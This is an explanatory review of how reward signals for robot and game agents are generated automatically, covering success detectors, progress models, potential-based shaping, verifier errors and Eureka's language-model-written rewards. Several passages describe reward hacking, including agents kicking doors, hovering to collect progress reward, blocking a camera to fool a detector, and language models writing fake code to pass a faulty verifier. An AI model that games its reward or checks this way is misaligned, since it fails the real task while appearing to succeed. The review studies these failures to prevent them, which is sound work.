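# Generating Reward Signals for Embodied Agents Automatically: Methods, Checks and Costs

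## What a reward signal is and why it is usually written by hand

An embodied agent is a program that perceives and acts in a three-dimensional world, through a robot's body or as a character in a simulator or video game. Engineers train many such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task repeatedly, receives numbers that score its behaviour, called the reward signal or reward, and adjusts its behaviour to raise them. People have usually written the program that computes the reward by hand, one task at a time, or have watched the attempts and judged them themselves. Both methods take more labour as the number of tasks grows, so researchers now try to generate rewards automatically.

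### Learning to open a drawer

Suppose a robot arm in front of a cabinet has the instruction "open the middle drawer". At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image and the arm's joint angles, and responds with an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. One attempt from start to end is an episode, and its recording is called a trajectory or rollout.

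The agent also receives a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$. Training does not aim at the largest next reward. It aims at the largest sum over the whole episode, with later rewards counting for less. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, give the standard formula for this sum, the discounted return of a trajectory $\tau$, which in shortened notation is

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

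The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.99, and the arm receives a single reward of 1 when the drawer opens. Opening the drawer at step 40 then gives a return of about 0.67, opening it at step 80 gives about 0.45, and never opening it gives 0. Training therefore favours policies that open the drawer soon, even though the reward has no separate term for speed.

The other common way to train the arm is imitation learning, which needs no reward. A person steers the arm through the task a number of times, and the policy is trained to reproduce the recorded actions. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can improve on the demonstrations, while imitation only copies them. Developers therefore often run imitation first and then reinforcement learning, which does need a reward. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned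 Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot policies, credits this second stage as the main reason policies outperform their human demonstrators.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward for the drawer, called a sparse reward, is 1 when it is open and 0 otherwise. It is short to write and stays close to what people want. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) describes training with short conditions, such as a bottle's height reaching 25 centimetres or a lightbulb's rotation exceeding one full turn. It adds small penalties, the same for every task, on joint speed and on how fast the actions change. The robot policy in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) learns from a variant in which the reward is -1 for each step, 0 for a successful ending and a large negative constant for a failed one, so the return in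 a successful episode is minus the number of steps until success. The only outside input this variant needs is one label per episode, success or failure.

An untrained arm almost never opens the drawer, so nearly every episode scores 0 and the learning algorithm has no better attempts to reinforce. The GRPO algorithm, for example, runs a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if all attempts in a group fail, every score equals the average and the group contributes nothing to learning. With groups of eight, this happens to about 92% of groups when the policy succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and to about 17% when it succeeds once in five.

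*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested the extreme case where the starting model never succeeds, using a language model on a graph-search puzzle rather than a robot. All four training methods stayed at zero success in that case, but all four worked in a setting where the model started at about 20% success. Two of the methods scored intermediate steps, but they derived those scores from further attempts by the same model, so the scores are also zero when every attempt fails. Intermediate feedback helps a failing policy only if it comes from a source other than the policy's own successes.

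A sparse reward also gives no information about what happened during an episode. An arm that gripped the handle and slipped scores 0, the same as one that never came near it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that a final success signal does not separate actions that advance the task from actions that change nothing or undo earlier work. A dense reward gives feedback during the episode, for instance a little more reward for every centimetre the gripper moves towards the handle. This can shorten training considerably. *Event2Reward* (2026) reports that a physical robot learning to insert a plug achieved ten successful episodes in a row after 15 minutes of training with a dense reward, against roughly 45 minutes with the sparse reward alone. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the ratio is only indicative.

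### Writing the reward by hand

ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.mobile_manipulation.open_cabinet_drawer* contains an example of such a reward. ManiSkill is a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, and in this one a wheeled robot with an arm has 100 steps to drive up to a cabinet and pull out a given drawer. The robot succeeds if the drawer has slid past a threshold and is nearly still. That threshold is 90% open in the written task description but 75% in the code.

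The dense reward has a term for reaching and a term for opening. With $d$ for the distance in metres between gripper and handle, $q$ for how far the drawer is out and $q^{*}$ for the threshold, it is

$$r = \bigl(1-\tanh(5d)\bigr) + 2\,\frac{q}{q^{*}}$$

The reaching term is about 0.1 when the gripper is 30 centimetres from the handle and about 0.54 at 10 centimetres. Once the drawer has moved even slightly, the code fixes this term at 2, so the arm no longer gains by hovering near the handle. The total reward is 3 per step when the drawer is halfway to the threshold. Past the threshold, the opening term jumps to 3, which brings the total to 5. The reward for full success is also 5, so there is no direct incentive to bring the drawer to rest, although the success condition requires it. The reward also does not require the gripper to hold the handle, so an arm that hooked the drawer's edge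 would score just as well.

A reward can take a long time to write by hand. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) reports that the reward for opening cabinet doors in an earlier version of the ManiSkill benchmark had more than 100 lines of code and more than 20 numbers to tune, and took the benchmark's developers over a month. Mu and colleagues also had to drop all single-door cabinets from their own experiments because a robot could open them by kicking the side of the door. This counted as success because the success condition didn't specify how the door had to be opened.

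*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) defines reward hacking as behaviour that exploits a flaw in the reward to score highly without doing the intended task. Dense rewards create more opportunities for it. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes the usual hand-made reward as a weighted sum of terms for things such as distance, speed and collisions, and notes that each added term is another way for the reward to diverge from the task.

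One form of extra feedback carries a guarantee against this. In potential-based shaping, the designer picks a function $\phi$ that scores how promising a state is (for the drawer, say, the fraction by which it is open) and adds only the change in that score to the original reward $R$:

$$R' = R + \gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$$

The added terms cancel when summed over an episode, leaving only the first and last potentials, so the arm gains nothing by repeatedly opening and closing the drawer. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) states that any policy that is best under $R'$ is also best under $R$. ManiSkill's drawer reward does not have this form because it rewards the positions of the gripper and drawer at every step, not the changes in those positions. Even with the guarantee, somebody still has to find a $\phi$ that helps.

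Most designers write rewards by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system in which a language model writes reward code, cites a survey by Booth and colleagues and reports that 92% of practitioners design rewards by manual trial and error and 89% call the results sub-optimal. The survey had only 24 respondents, and the 92% represents 22 of them. The 89% is harder to trace. Four respondents said they had seen no sub-optimal behaviour after training, which leaves 83%. The question was also about the agent's behaviour, which some respondents blamed on the learning algorithm rather than the reward. Seven respondents had caught an agent using a loophole in the reward.

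An experiment in the same paper provides better evidence. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them graduate students, under an hour to train an agent on a small grid. The agent had to eat as often as possible, but could eat only when it was not thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. 53% of the participants submitted rewards that did not encode the task. One chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. The best policy under the discounted sum of these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step without risking thirst on the walk to the food, even though the numbers seem to rank the four situations sensibly. Most participants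 (83%) chose rewards by judging each situation on its own, forgetting that the agent would add the rewards up.

In the same experiments, one reward function led to an average score of 232,055 with one standard learning algorithm and 107 with another. A reward that someone has tuned by trial and error may therefore suit only the algorithm they used, and may have to be tuned again when the algorithm changes.

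### Three ways to check success

Even a sparse reward needs a way to check whether the task is done, such as whether a drawer is open. *SIMA 2* (2025), from the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind, presents an agent that plays 3D games from the screen image using keyboard and mouse commands. The team measured the agent's success across about a dozen virtual worlds in three ways.

The most exact check reads the environment's internal state. A program looks up where the cube is, or whether wood has entered the inventory, and compares the value with a condition. ManiSkill's drawer check works this way. This method can check anything the simulator stores as a variable, but only where developers can access those variables. The SIMA Team could use it only in research environments and a Minecraft benchmark, because commercial games do not generally expose their state. Physical kitchens do not expose their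 state either. Zhang and colleagues judge state access practical in simulation and instrumented settings but often unrealistic elsewhere.

For commercial games such as *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*, the team wrote programs that work from the screen. They use text recognition to find pop-ups and menu entries that signal an event, or they check pixel colours and the agent's key presses. Each check has to be written by hand but then runs at scale for almost no cost. The checks depend on what the game displays, so picking up an item is easy to detect if it triggers a message, but building something "next to the river" is hard to detect. An agent can also pass by accident if the right text appears briefly. On some tasks, the team therefore required the text to stay on screen for several seconds. On others, it limited how many actions the agent could take after finishing.

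Human raters judged all the other tasks by watching a video of each attempt and deciding whether the agent had done what the instruction asked. Because raters disagree, the SIMA Team collected five independent ratings per video. Human rating covers the widest range of tasks, including the drawer in a real kitchen, but it is also the most expensive check, especially for reinforcement learning, where 10,000 training episodes at five ratings each would require 50,000 viewings. The team used the ratings to evaluate agents and calibrate reward models, and ran its reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could verify.

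Real-robot projects often use a small image classifier trained to recognise success in one task. *PAKT* (2026) uses a separate classifier for each of its four assembly tasks, which include inserting a peg and inserting a memory module. The robot receives a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's score exceeds 0.85. According to the paper, one shared classifier would not work because success looks too different from task to task. Once trained, a classifier judges every episode without a person watching, but adding a new task would require training another one.

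### Four jobs that "automatic" may cover

Creating any reward involves four separate jobs. A person or a program must choose the task (open the middle drawer), define success (which joint belongs to the middle drawer, how far it must open, and how still it must be), judge each episode against that definition, and shape the intermediate feedback that makes the task learnable. A method can automate one of these jobs and leave the others to people, and papers use "automatic" to refer to quite different combinations of them.

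| Job | ManiSkill's drawer task | SIMA 2's main reinforcement learning stage | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | People; a program then picks the cabinet and drawer at random | Mostly paid participants, who explored the games and suggested tasks | People |
| Defining success | People | People, with a verification function for each task | People, in the form of a fitness function |
| Judging each episode | Program | Program | Program |
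| Shaping intermediate feedback | People | Extra shaped rewards on some tasks | Language model |

With an ordinary hand-written reward, judging is already automatic because a program can read the outcome directly from the simulator or game screen. Ma and colleagues automate the shaping, which took ManiSkill's developers a month for cabinet doors. People still have to give their system a task description and a fitness function, the trusted measure of success it uses to compare candidate rewards. In a later stage of *SIMA 2*, Google's Gemini models both propose the tasks and score the attempts. On a real robot, a person can define an open drawer in a sentence, but the difficulty is getting a program to judge from camera images whether the arm has opened it.

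## Choosing what the reward measures and how accurate it must be

Before building a program that judges the drawer from camera images, a developer has to decide what it should output. The program could score the finished episode, estimate at each moment how far the task has advanced, estimate how much the last action helped, or pick the better of two episodes. This choice affects what training data the program needs and how much its mistakes distort the policy.

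### Outcome, progress, change and ranking

An outcome score needs only one judgement per episode and usually measures what people care about, but it cannot guide a policy that always fails.

A progress score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, given to each moment of the episode. Zhang and colleagues call it the most direct and reusable kind of output, but warn that its meaning varies between models. A score of 0.6 may mean that 60% of the work is done, that success is 60% likely, or only that the camera image and the instruction have a similarity of 0.6.

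Other models compare the observations before and after an action and output the change in progress, which is negative if the action undid earlier work. This suits reinforcement learning because it scores each action directly. But calculating total progress requires adding up the changes, and their errors add up too. If a model overestimates every change by 0.01 of a task, its total is too high by a whole task after 100 steps.

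A ranking shows which of two episodes or images is better, but not by how much. People and models can usually rank more easily than they can give calibrated scores, especially for failures. If an arm pulls a drawer halfway out, loses the handle and knocks the drawer shut again, it is hard to score each moment of the episode but easy to see that a successful episode is better. For this reason, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on both progress scores for expert demonstrations and comparisons for failed attempts that nobody has scored. It cuts both videos in a pair to eight frames so that the model cannot use length as a clue to quality. The learning algorithm needs a number, so developers still have to convert rankings into scores.

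### Why progress is not elapsed time

The easiest way to label progress is by elapsed time. Liang and colleagues give frame $t$ of a successful demonstration with $T$ frames the label $t/T$. This label is accurate only if the task advances at a constant rate. If an arm spends ten seconds finding the handle and one second pulling, the label reaches 0.91 while the drawer is still shut.

A single image may also not show how far a task has progressed. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a robot has to pick up and place several objects. The first and second picks can look almost identical, although one more object has been placed by the second. A model given only the current image has to score both moments about the same. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, note that if an image fits both 20% and 70% progress, a model trained to minimise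 squared error will output about 45%, which is wrong in either case. Their own model keeps a memory of earlier frames and outputs a probability for each level of progress. It then selects whichever likely level is closest to its previous estimate.

Clock-based labels also never go down, even when the robot loses progress. Wang and colleagues had people mark the stages of each task and the frames where something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Each stage is worth a fixed share of total progress. Progress rises steadily within a stage, falls during a marked error, and then climbs again to reach the stage's full value by its end. The speed of the fall is a convention rather than a measurement, and it never exceeds the speed of the rise before it. Mistakes can be scarce in demonstration data. The 1,953 parcel-handling episodes contained only 18 marked errors, while the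 1,203 medicine-bottle episodes, some of which included a robot acting on its own, contained 400.

### Binary and graded rewards in Robomimic

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested which kind of episode score trains a policy best when a model has to learn the score from video. They used three robot-arm tasks from Robomimic, a simulated benchmark, where the simulator supplies the true score. They trained versions of the same vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input, each to predict one of three scores for a whole episode: success or failure, progress on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, or progress in five levels. They then used each version's scores as the reward to improve a policy already trained on demonstrations. They ran each setup with three random seeds.

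Both progress rewards trained policies almost as well as the simulator's exact success signal, while the learned success-or-failure reward did clearly worse. The exact signal was also binary, so the problem came from learning the reward from video rather than from the binary form itself. This is probably because a binary model has to label every near miss as a success or a failure, so a small misjudgement flips the entire reward, whereas with five levels it shifts the reward by one level. Five levels worked as well as the continuous score, and Lee and colleagues chose them for their dataset because people can label them more consistently.

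They also tested whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. They took several training snapshots of the five-level model, plus the original VLM, measured each one's error on held-out episodes, and ran reinforcement learning to convergence with each. Accuracy and final policy performance correlated at $r = 0.83$. This is good evidence that a poor reward model trains a poor policy, but weaker evidence for choosing between two good reward models, because the comparison ranged from the original VLM to a fully trained reward model and covered only three tasks.

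### Paying for progress without changing the task

Giving the agent its progress score as a reward at every step can go badly wrong. Suppose the drawer is 90% open, 100 steps remain, the discount factor is 0.99, and the episode ends once the drawer is fully open. Finishing earns a task reward of 1. The table shows the discounted return for three things the arm could do.

| What the arm does | Task reward only | Task reward plus raw progress at every step | Task reward plus potential-based shaping |
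|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes at once | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Waits 50 steps, then finishes | 0.61 | 36.8 | −0.29 |
| Holds the drawer at 90% until time runs out | 0 | 57.1 | −0.9 |

With raw progress rewards, hovering yields more than 28 times as much reward as finishing, because finishing stops the progress rewards. Hovering would still yield more if the task reward were raised to 10. Finishing would be the better choice again if the episode continued after success and the agent received the full progress reward for the open drawer at each remaining step.

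Potential-based shaping, described above, solves the problem more generally. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged for any potential $\phi$. The proof is short. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of the added terms is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\bigl[\gamma\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\bigr]=\gamma^{T}\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)$$

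The potentials in between cancel in pairs. If the final potential is zero, only $-\phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. In the table, every entry in the last column is 0.9 below the entry for the task reward alone. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

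The final potential must be zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this applies to episodes that run out of time as well as those that end in success. Otherwise, the agent keeps a bonus for stopping in a promising position. The factor $\gamma$ also matters. If a developer rewards the plain change in progress, pushing the drawer out by 10% and letting it slide back gains 0.1 at one step and loses 0.099 (after discounting) at the next. The net gain is tiny, but the arm can repeat the movement. With $\gamma$ in the formula, this movement earns exactly as much reward as standing still.

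Potential-based shaping does not guarantee faster learning. Müller and Kudenko show that with a positive potential, very small improvements receive a negative reward: moving the drawer from 90% to 90.5% open gives $0.99\times0.905-0.9$, or about −0.004. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each state is. The potential can therefore speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how good those estimates are. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping was only marginally faster than ordinary shaping, but its terms were much less sensitive to how strongly the designer weighted them.

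### Learning the potential from pairs of images

Someone still has to supply $\phi$. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, present VLM-PBRS, a method that learns it from a VLM's rankings. The agent first explores without guidance and saves camera images. The method then draws random pairs of these images and gives them to a VLM along with a short description of the goal. The VLM describes what the images share and how they differ, and then answers which one is closer to the goal, or that it has no preference. A smaller network learns a score $r(s)$ for each image such that the probability of image $i$ winning against image $j$ is

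$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r(i)}}{e^{r(i)}+e^{r(j)}}$$

The method squeezes this score into a range of 0 to 0.9 and uses it as the potential. The upper limit is below the task reward of 1, so the agent is still rewarded for reaching the goal. As the agent reaches new states, the method collects new rankings, retrains the network and recalculates the rewards of stored experience.

Müller and Kudenko tested this on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, using VLMs small enough to run on one graphics card. The rankings were poor, with accuracy between 48% and 75%, when always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. On four of the tasks, the VLM chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed. Training was still faster than with the sparse reward alone on all five tasks where the rankings beat chance, and slightly faster on the other two. RL-VLM-F, an earlier method,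 uses the learned score directly as a reward. With the sparse reward added, it did about as well as VLM-PBRS on two of the five tasks but interfered with learning on the other three.

In a separate test on opening a door, Müller and Kudenko replaced the VLM with a simulated labeller whose accuracy they could set. The labels began to help when about 60% of them were correct. With every label wrong, the agent started slowly but still learned the task, as the theory predicts. It ended up doing better than the agent with only the sparse reward, so some of the method's benefit probably comes from making the agent explore more rather than from the information in the VLM's labels.

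VLM-PBRS automates only the intermediate feedback. The task reward still comes from the simulator, which checks whether the drawer is open. Shaping is guaranteed not to change which policies are optimal under the task reward, so if a camera-based success detector supplies that reward instead, the detector's mistakes remain.

### How detector errors affect training

Suppose the policy succeeds in a fraction $p$ of episodes. The detector accepts a fraction $t$ of the successes (the true-positive rate) and a fraction $f$ of the failures (the false-positive rate). The expected reward is then

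$$\mathbb{E}[r]=tp+f(1-p)=f+(t-f)\,p$$

If $t$ and $f$ are constant, errors add $f$ to every policy's expected reward, which does not change the ranking of policies. They also multiply the benefit of succeeding more often by $t-f$. A detector with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$ therefore keeps 80% of the learning signal, and the best policy is still the one that succeeds most often.

The share of rewarded episodes that are real successes can be much lower than this suggests. When 5% of episodes succeed ($p=5\%$), the detector correctly accepts 4.5% of all episodes and wrongly accepts 9.5%, so only about 32% of the rewarded episodes are real successes. At $p=50\%$, the share is 90%. Early in training, when successes are rare, reducing false positives helps far more than catching missed successes. At $p=5\%$, raising the true positive rate $t$ to 1 increases the share only to 34%, while cutting the false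 positive rate $f$ to 0.01 increases it to 83%.

Training can still work from such a poor start. If a policy learns to reproduce its rewarded episodes in the proportions in which they occur, each round multiplies the odds of success by $t/f$. That ratio is 9 here, so the success rate rises from 5% to 32% after one round and to 81% after two. These gains depend on the error rates staying constant.

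Most recent experiments on this question use language models rather than robots. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks the model's answers to maths or coding problems, as a success detector checks a robot's attempts at a task. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses the GRPO algorithm and finds that the sign of $t-f$ decides the result. Correct answers come to dominate if it is positive and wrong answers if it is negative, while at zero the model drifts. In experiments that flipped rewards at random while training a model to write Python code, accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicted. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports that models trained on code lost about one percentage point of accuracy or less with up to 20% noise, and about two points with 30%, although the confidence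 intervals allow for larger losses.

Random errors are not always so harmless with a realistic amount of training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, a model still scored 72% on a maths test after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without noise. A different model collapsed at 30% noise. The survey's figures for Rad and colleagues' experiment show that with $t-f$ at 0.3, final accuracy fell from 20.8% to 16.0% when most errors were missed successes and to 14.6% when most were false positives.

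The bigger danger is an error rate that depends on what the agent does. Suppose the drawer detector accepts 9% of ordinary failures, but 95% of failures in which the gripper blocks the camera's view of the drawer. If the gripper blocks the view in 1% of failed episodes, the overall false-positive rate is still only about 10%. But a policy that always blocks the camera and never opens the drawer would receive an average reward of 0.95, while a policy that opens the drawer every time would receive 0.9, the detector's true-positive rate.

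Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained language models to add and subtract decimals and built specific faults into an otherwise perfect verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and caught up. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", they learned to write imitation code with arbitrary results. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect verifier. The word was rare at first, so this outcome was hard to predict from the initial error rate.

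Another of their faults made the verifier accept answers that were close to correct. A similar problem is common in robotics, where a camera-based detector might accept a drawer that is almost open. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost every attempt received the same reward. The models stopped improving well short of what they achieved with a perfect verifier. A partly trained policy produces many near misses, so they matter more here than obvious failures.

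*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence from simulated agents. In three game-like environments, agents given extra rewards for how closely their behaviour matched written instructions did worse than agents given only a bonus for seeing new things. Huang and colleagues then tested the two types of error separately, using artificial rewards, and found that false positives lowered the final score more than false negatives. The study used old image-and-text models, so it is weak evidence of how often a current VLM would make such mistakes, but the difference between the two types of error does not depend on which model makes them.

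Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that the rewards and other information available during ordinary RLVR training are generally not enough to detect or identify the wrong answers a verifier accepts, so someone has to check a sample of episodes by other means. One check at the start may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model producing the answers became stronger.

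### Measuring accuracy

Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of recorded episodes before training a policy with it. This test misses any mistake that those episodes don't trigger. If the robot always handles the object named in the instruction, for example, a model that ignores the instruction can get a perfect score. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot reward models, therefore also pairs each successful video with altered instructions, such as ones naming a different target object, and checks that the model's progress estimate is highest for the correct instruction.

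**Mean absolute error (MAE)** is the average distance between the predicted score $\hat r_i$ and the true score $r_i$ over $N$ episodes:

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i-r_i|$$

On a five-level scale, an MAE of 0.5 could mean that half the episodes are off by one level, or that one in eight is off by four, with complete failures scored as complete successes. MAE doesn't distinguish between these cases, or between scores that are too high and too low.

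**Value-order correlation (VOC)** tests whether predicted progress rises during a successful episode. It is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and time, so it depends only on their order. It is 1 if every later moment scores higher and −1 if every later moment scores lower. A model that ignores the video and outputs the elapsed time therefore scores 1. To detect this kind of model, Liu and colleagues play an episode forwards and then backwards as one continuous video. They average the correlation with rising progress in the first half and the correlation with falling progress in the second. Such a model scores 1 on the first half and −1 on the second, so its average is 0.

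VOC also does not cover failures. A model that correctly lowers its estimate after a real setback would lose points. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), which trains a reward model on robots that retry after a mistake, computes VOC only on clean successes and checks separately that the model's score drops and rebounds around each retry. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90 for tracking progress over time, the highest of any model without task-specific examples, but only 13 for handling failures and recoveries.

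**Kendall's tau** compares two orderings pair by pair. A pair counts +1 if the orderings agree, −1 if they disagree and 0 if either has a tie, and tau is the average. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) uses tau to compare predicted rewards with a simulator's true rewards, and explains that without ties a tau of 0.5 means 75% of pairs are in the right order. The items can be moments within one episode or whole episodes. *RynnValue* (2026) compares whole episodes to check whether a model ranks successful attempts above clumsy ones and clumsy ones above failures. Tau doesn't measure the size of the scores. A model that gives failures 0.97, clumsy attempts 0.98 and successes 0.99 gets a perfect tau, but a developer who rewards everything above 0.9 would reward all the failures.

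**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Liu and colleagues report almost the same quantity as "success accuracy", but count ties as zero. Unlike plain accuracy, AUROC does not depend on how many of the test episodes are successes. But it averages over all thresholds, and training with a binary reward uses only one. Suppose 10% of failures score above every success and the rest score below every success. AUROC is then 0.9, but any threshold low enough to accept a single success also accepts at least 10% of failures. For a policy that succeeds in 5% of attempts, about two-thirds of the rewarded episodes would be failures even if the detector accepted every success.

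## Having a language model write the reward as code

Reward code that reads the simulator's state, such as ManiSkill's drawer reward, can take people a long time to write. In 2023, researchers began giving this job to language models. The model receives a description of the task and the variables it may use, such as the gripper's position and how far the drawer is open. It returns a function that computes a reward from these variables at every step. People can read this function, and it can run in thousands of simulated copies of the task at once without calling the model again.

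The model has to choose variables that express the task. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of keeping an object stable. This is clear in English, but code could measure stability by orientation, contact force, visual motion or a mix of these.

Language to Rewards, an early system from 2023, restricts the model to picking reward functions that people have already written and setting their parameters. As Ma and colleagues describe it, one model call fills in a template that describes the desired motion, and a second translates the description into calls to those functions, such as one that rewards a small distance between two objects. This restriction rules out many errors, but people have to write the template and the functions for each kind of robot, and the model can't reward anything the functions leave out. Ma and colleagues built their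 own version for a task in which two robot hands pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The resulting reward gave equal weight to minimising six distances, and the policy trained on it succeeded in 7% of attempts.

Text2Reward, also from 2023, lets the model write the whole reward function. The model is given a description of the environment as Python classes, and a person can comment on the result in plain language for the model to revise. Free-form code automates the choice of variables and how they combine, but it also allows a more serious kind of error, because code can run without problems and still reward the wrong thing.

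### How Eureka searches for a reward

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in October 2023, replaces most of the human comments with repeated training runs. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked as follows:

1. A script extracts the part of the environment's source code that computes the agent's observations. GPT-4 receives this code, a short task description and general advice, such as returning each term of the reward separately along with the total.
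2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions independently. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each working candidate.
4. The fitness function, the trusted measure of success, scores the policies. The search keeps only the reward that produced the best one.
5. A program summarises that reward's training run as text. The summary lists the value of each reward term at ten points during training, along with success rates and episode lengths.
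6. GPT-4 receives the best reward, the summary and some rules of thumb. It should rescale a term that dwarfs the others, change or drop a term that stays flat, and start again if success stays near zero. It then writes 16 new candidates, a step called mutation.

Each search tries 80 candidates over five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, or up to 400 candidates in total.

The text summary matters because a fitness score shows that a reward failed but not which term caused the failure. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, the average result on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6%. Mutation also helped, since two rounds of 16 candidates produced better rewards than one round of 32.

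### A generated reward, line by line

One of the rewards that Ma and colleagues published is for a simulated hand that turns an object to a target orientation, then to another, and so on. The fitness function counts consecutive successes. GPT-4's first version had a single term:

| Line, in shortened notation | What it does |
|---|---|
| `d = abs(dot(object_rot, goal_rot) - 1) / 2` | Compares the two orientations, each stored as four numbers called a quaternion. If the quaternions match, their dot product is 1 and `d` is 0. |
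| `rotation_reward = exp(-20 * d)` | Gives 1 for a perfect match, about 0.71 if the object is 30 degrees off and about 0.05 if it is 90 degrees off. |
| `rotation_temp = 20` | Has no effect. It names the constant 20, but the line above has already used the number directly. |
| `total_reward = rotation_reward` | Makes this term the whole reward. |

The first line is wrong because it ignores that every orientation has two quaternions, one the negative of the other. If the simulator reports the opposite one, the dot product is −1 and a perfectly aligned object receives almost no reward. The policy trained with this reward still reached 9.29 consecutive successes.

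According to the text summary, the rotation reward stayed near 0.3 for most of training while the success count kept rising. GPT-4 judged the term adequate and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. With $\omega$ for the object's rotation speed in radians per second, the new total is

$$r = r_{\text{rotation}} - p,\qquad p=\begin{cases}e^{-10(\omega-5)} & \text{if } \omega>5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

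The penalty shrinks as the object spins faster because the exponent has a minus sign, although GPT-4 described it as a penalty for large angular velocities. It is nearly 1 just above the threshold, 0.37 at a speed of 5.1, less than 0.01 at 5.5 and practically zero at 10.

The score still rose to 10.43, so the search counted the change as an improvement. The rise may be due to chance, because Eureka trains only one policy per candidate. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained five policies with each final Eureka reward for this task, and the policies' scores had a standard deviation of about 1. Eureka does not check whether the code matches GPT-4's explanation of it, and its only safeguard is the fitness function.

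### Eureka's results and its dependence on a fitness function

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. They report that its rewards outperformed the expert-written ones on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The normalised score is

$$\frac{\text{Eureka}-\text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human}-\text{Sparse}|}$$

Each name stands for the fitness of policies trained with that reward, and "Sparse" means training on the fitness function directly. A score of 1 means the reward does as well as the expert's. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few tasks had extreme values. On one of these, a robot arm opening a drawer, a Eureka reward scored 11.98. The reward's main term is $e^{20q}$, where $q$ is how far the drawer is out. It grows from 1 when the drawer is closed to about 2,400 at the success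 threshold of 0.39, while the two terms for reaching and gripping the handle never exceed 1 each.

The 83% corresponds to 24 of the 29 tasks and seems to include ties, since in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. Eureka had an advantage because its reward was the best of up to 400 candidates, chosen by the same measure as the final test. However, the benchmark's developers had tuned the training settings for the experts' rewards, which favored the experts.

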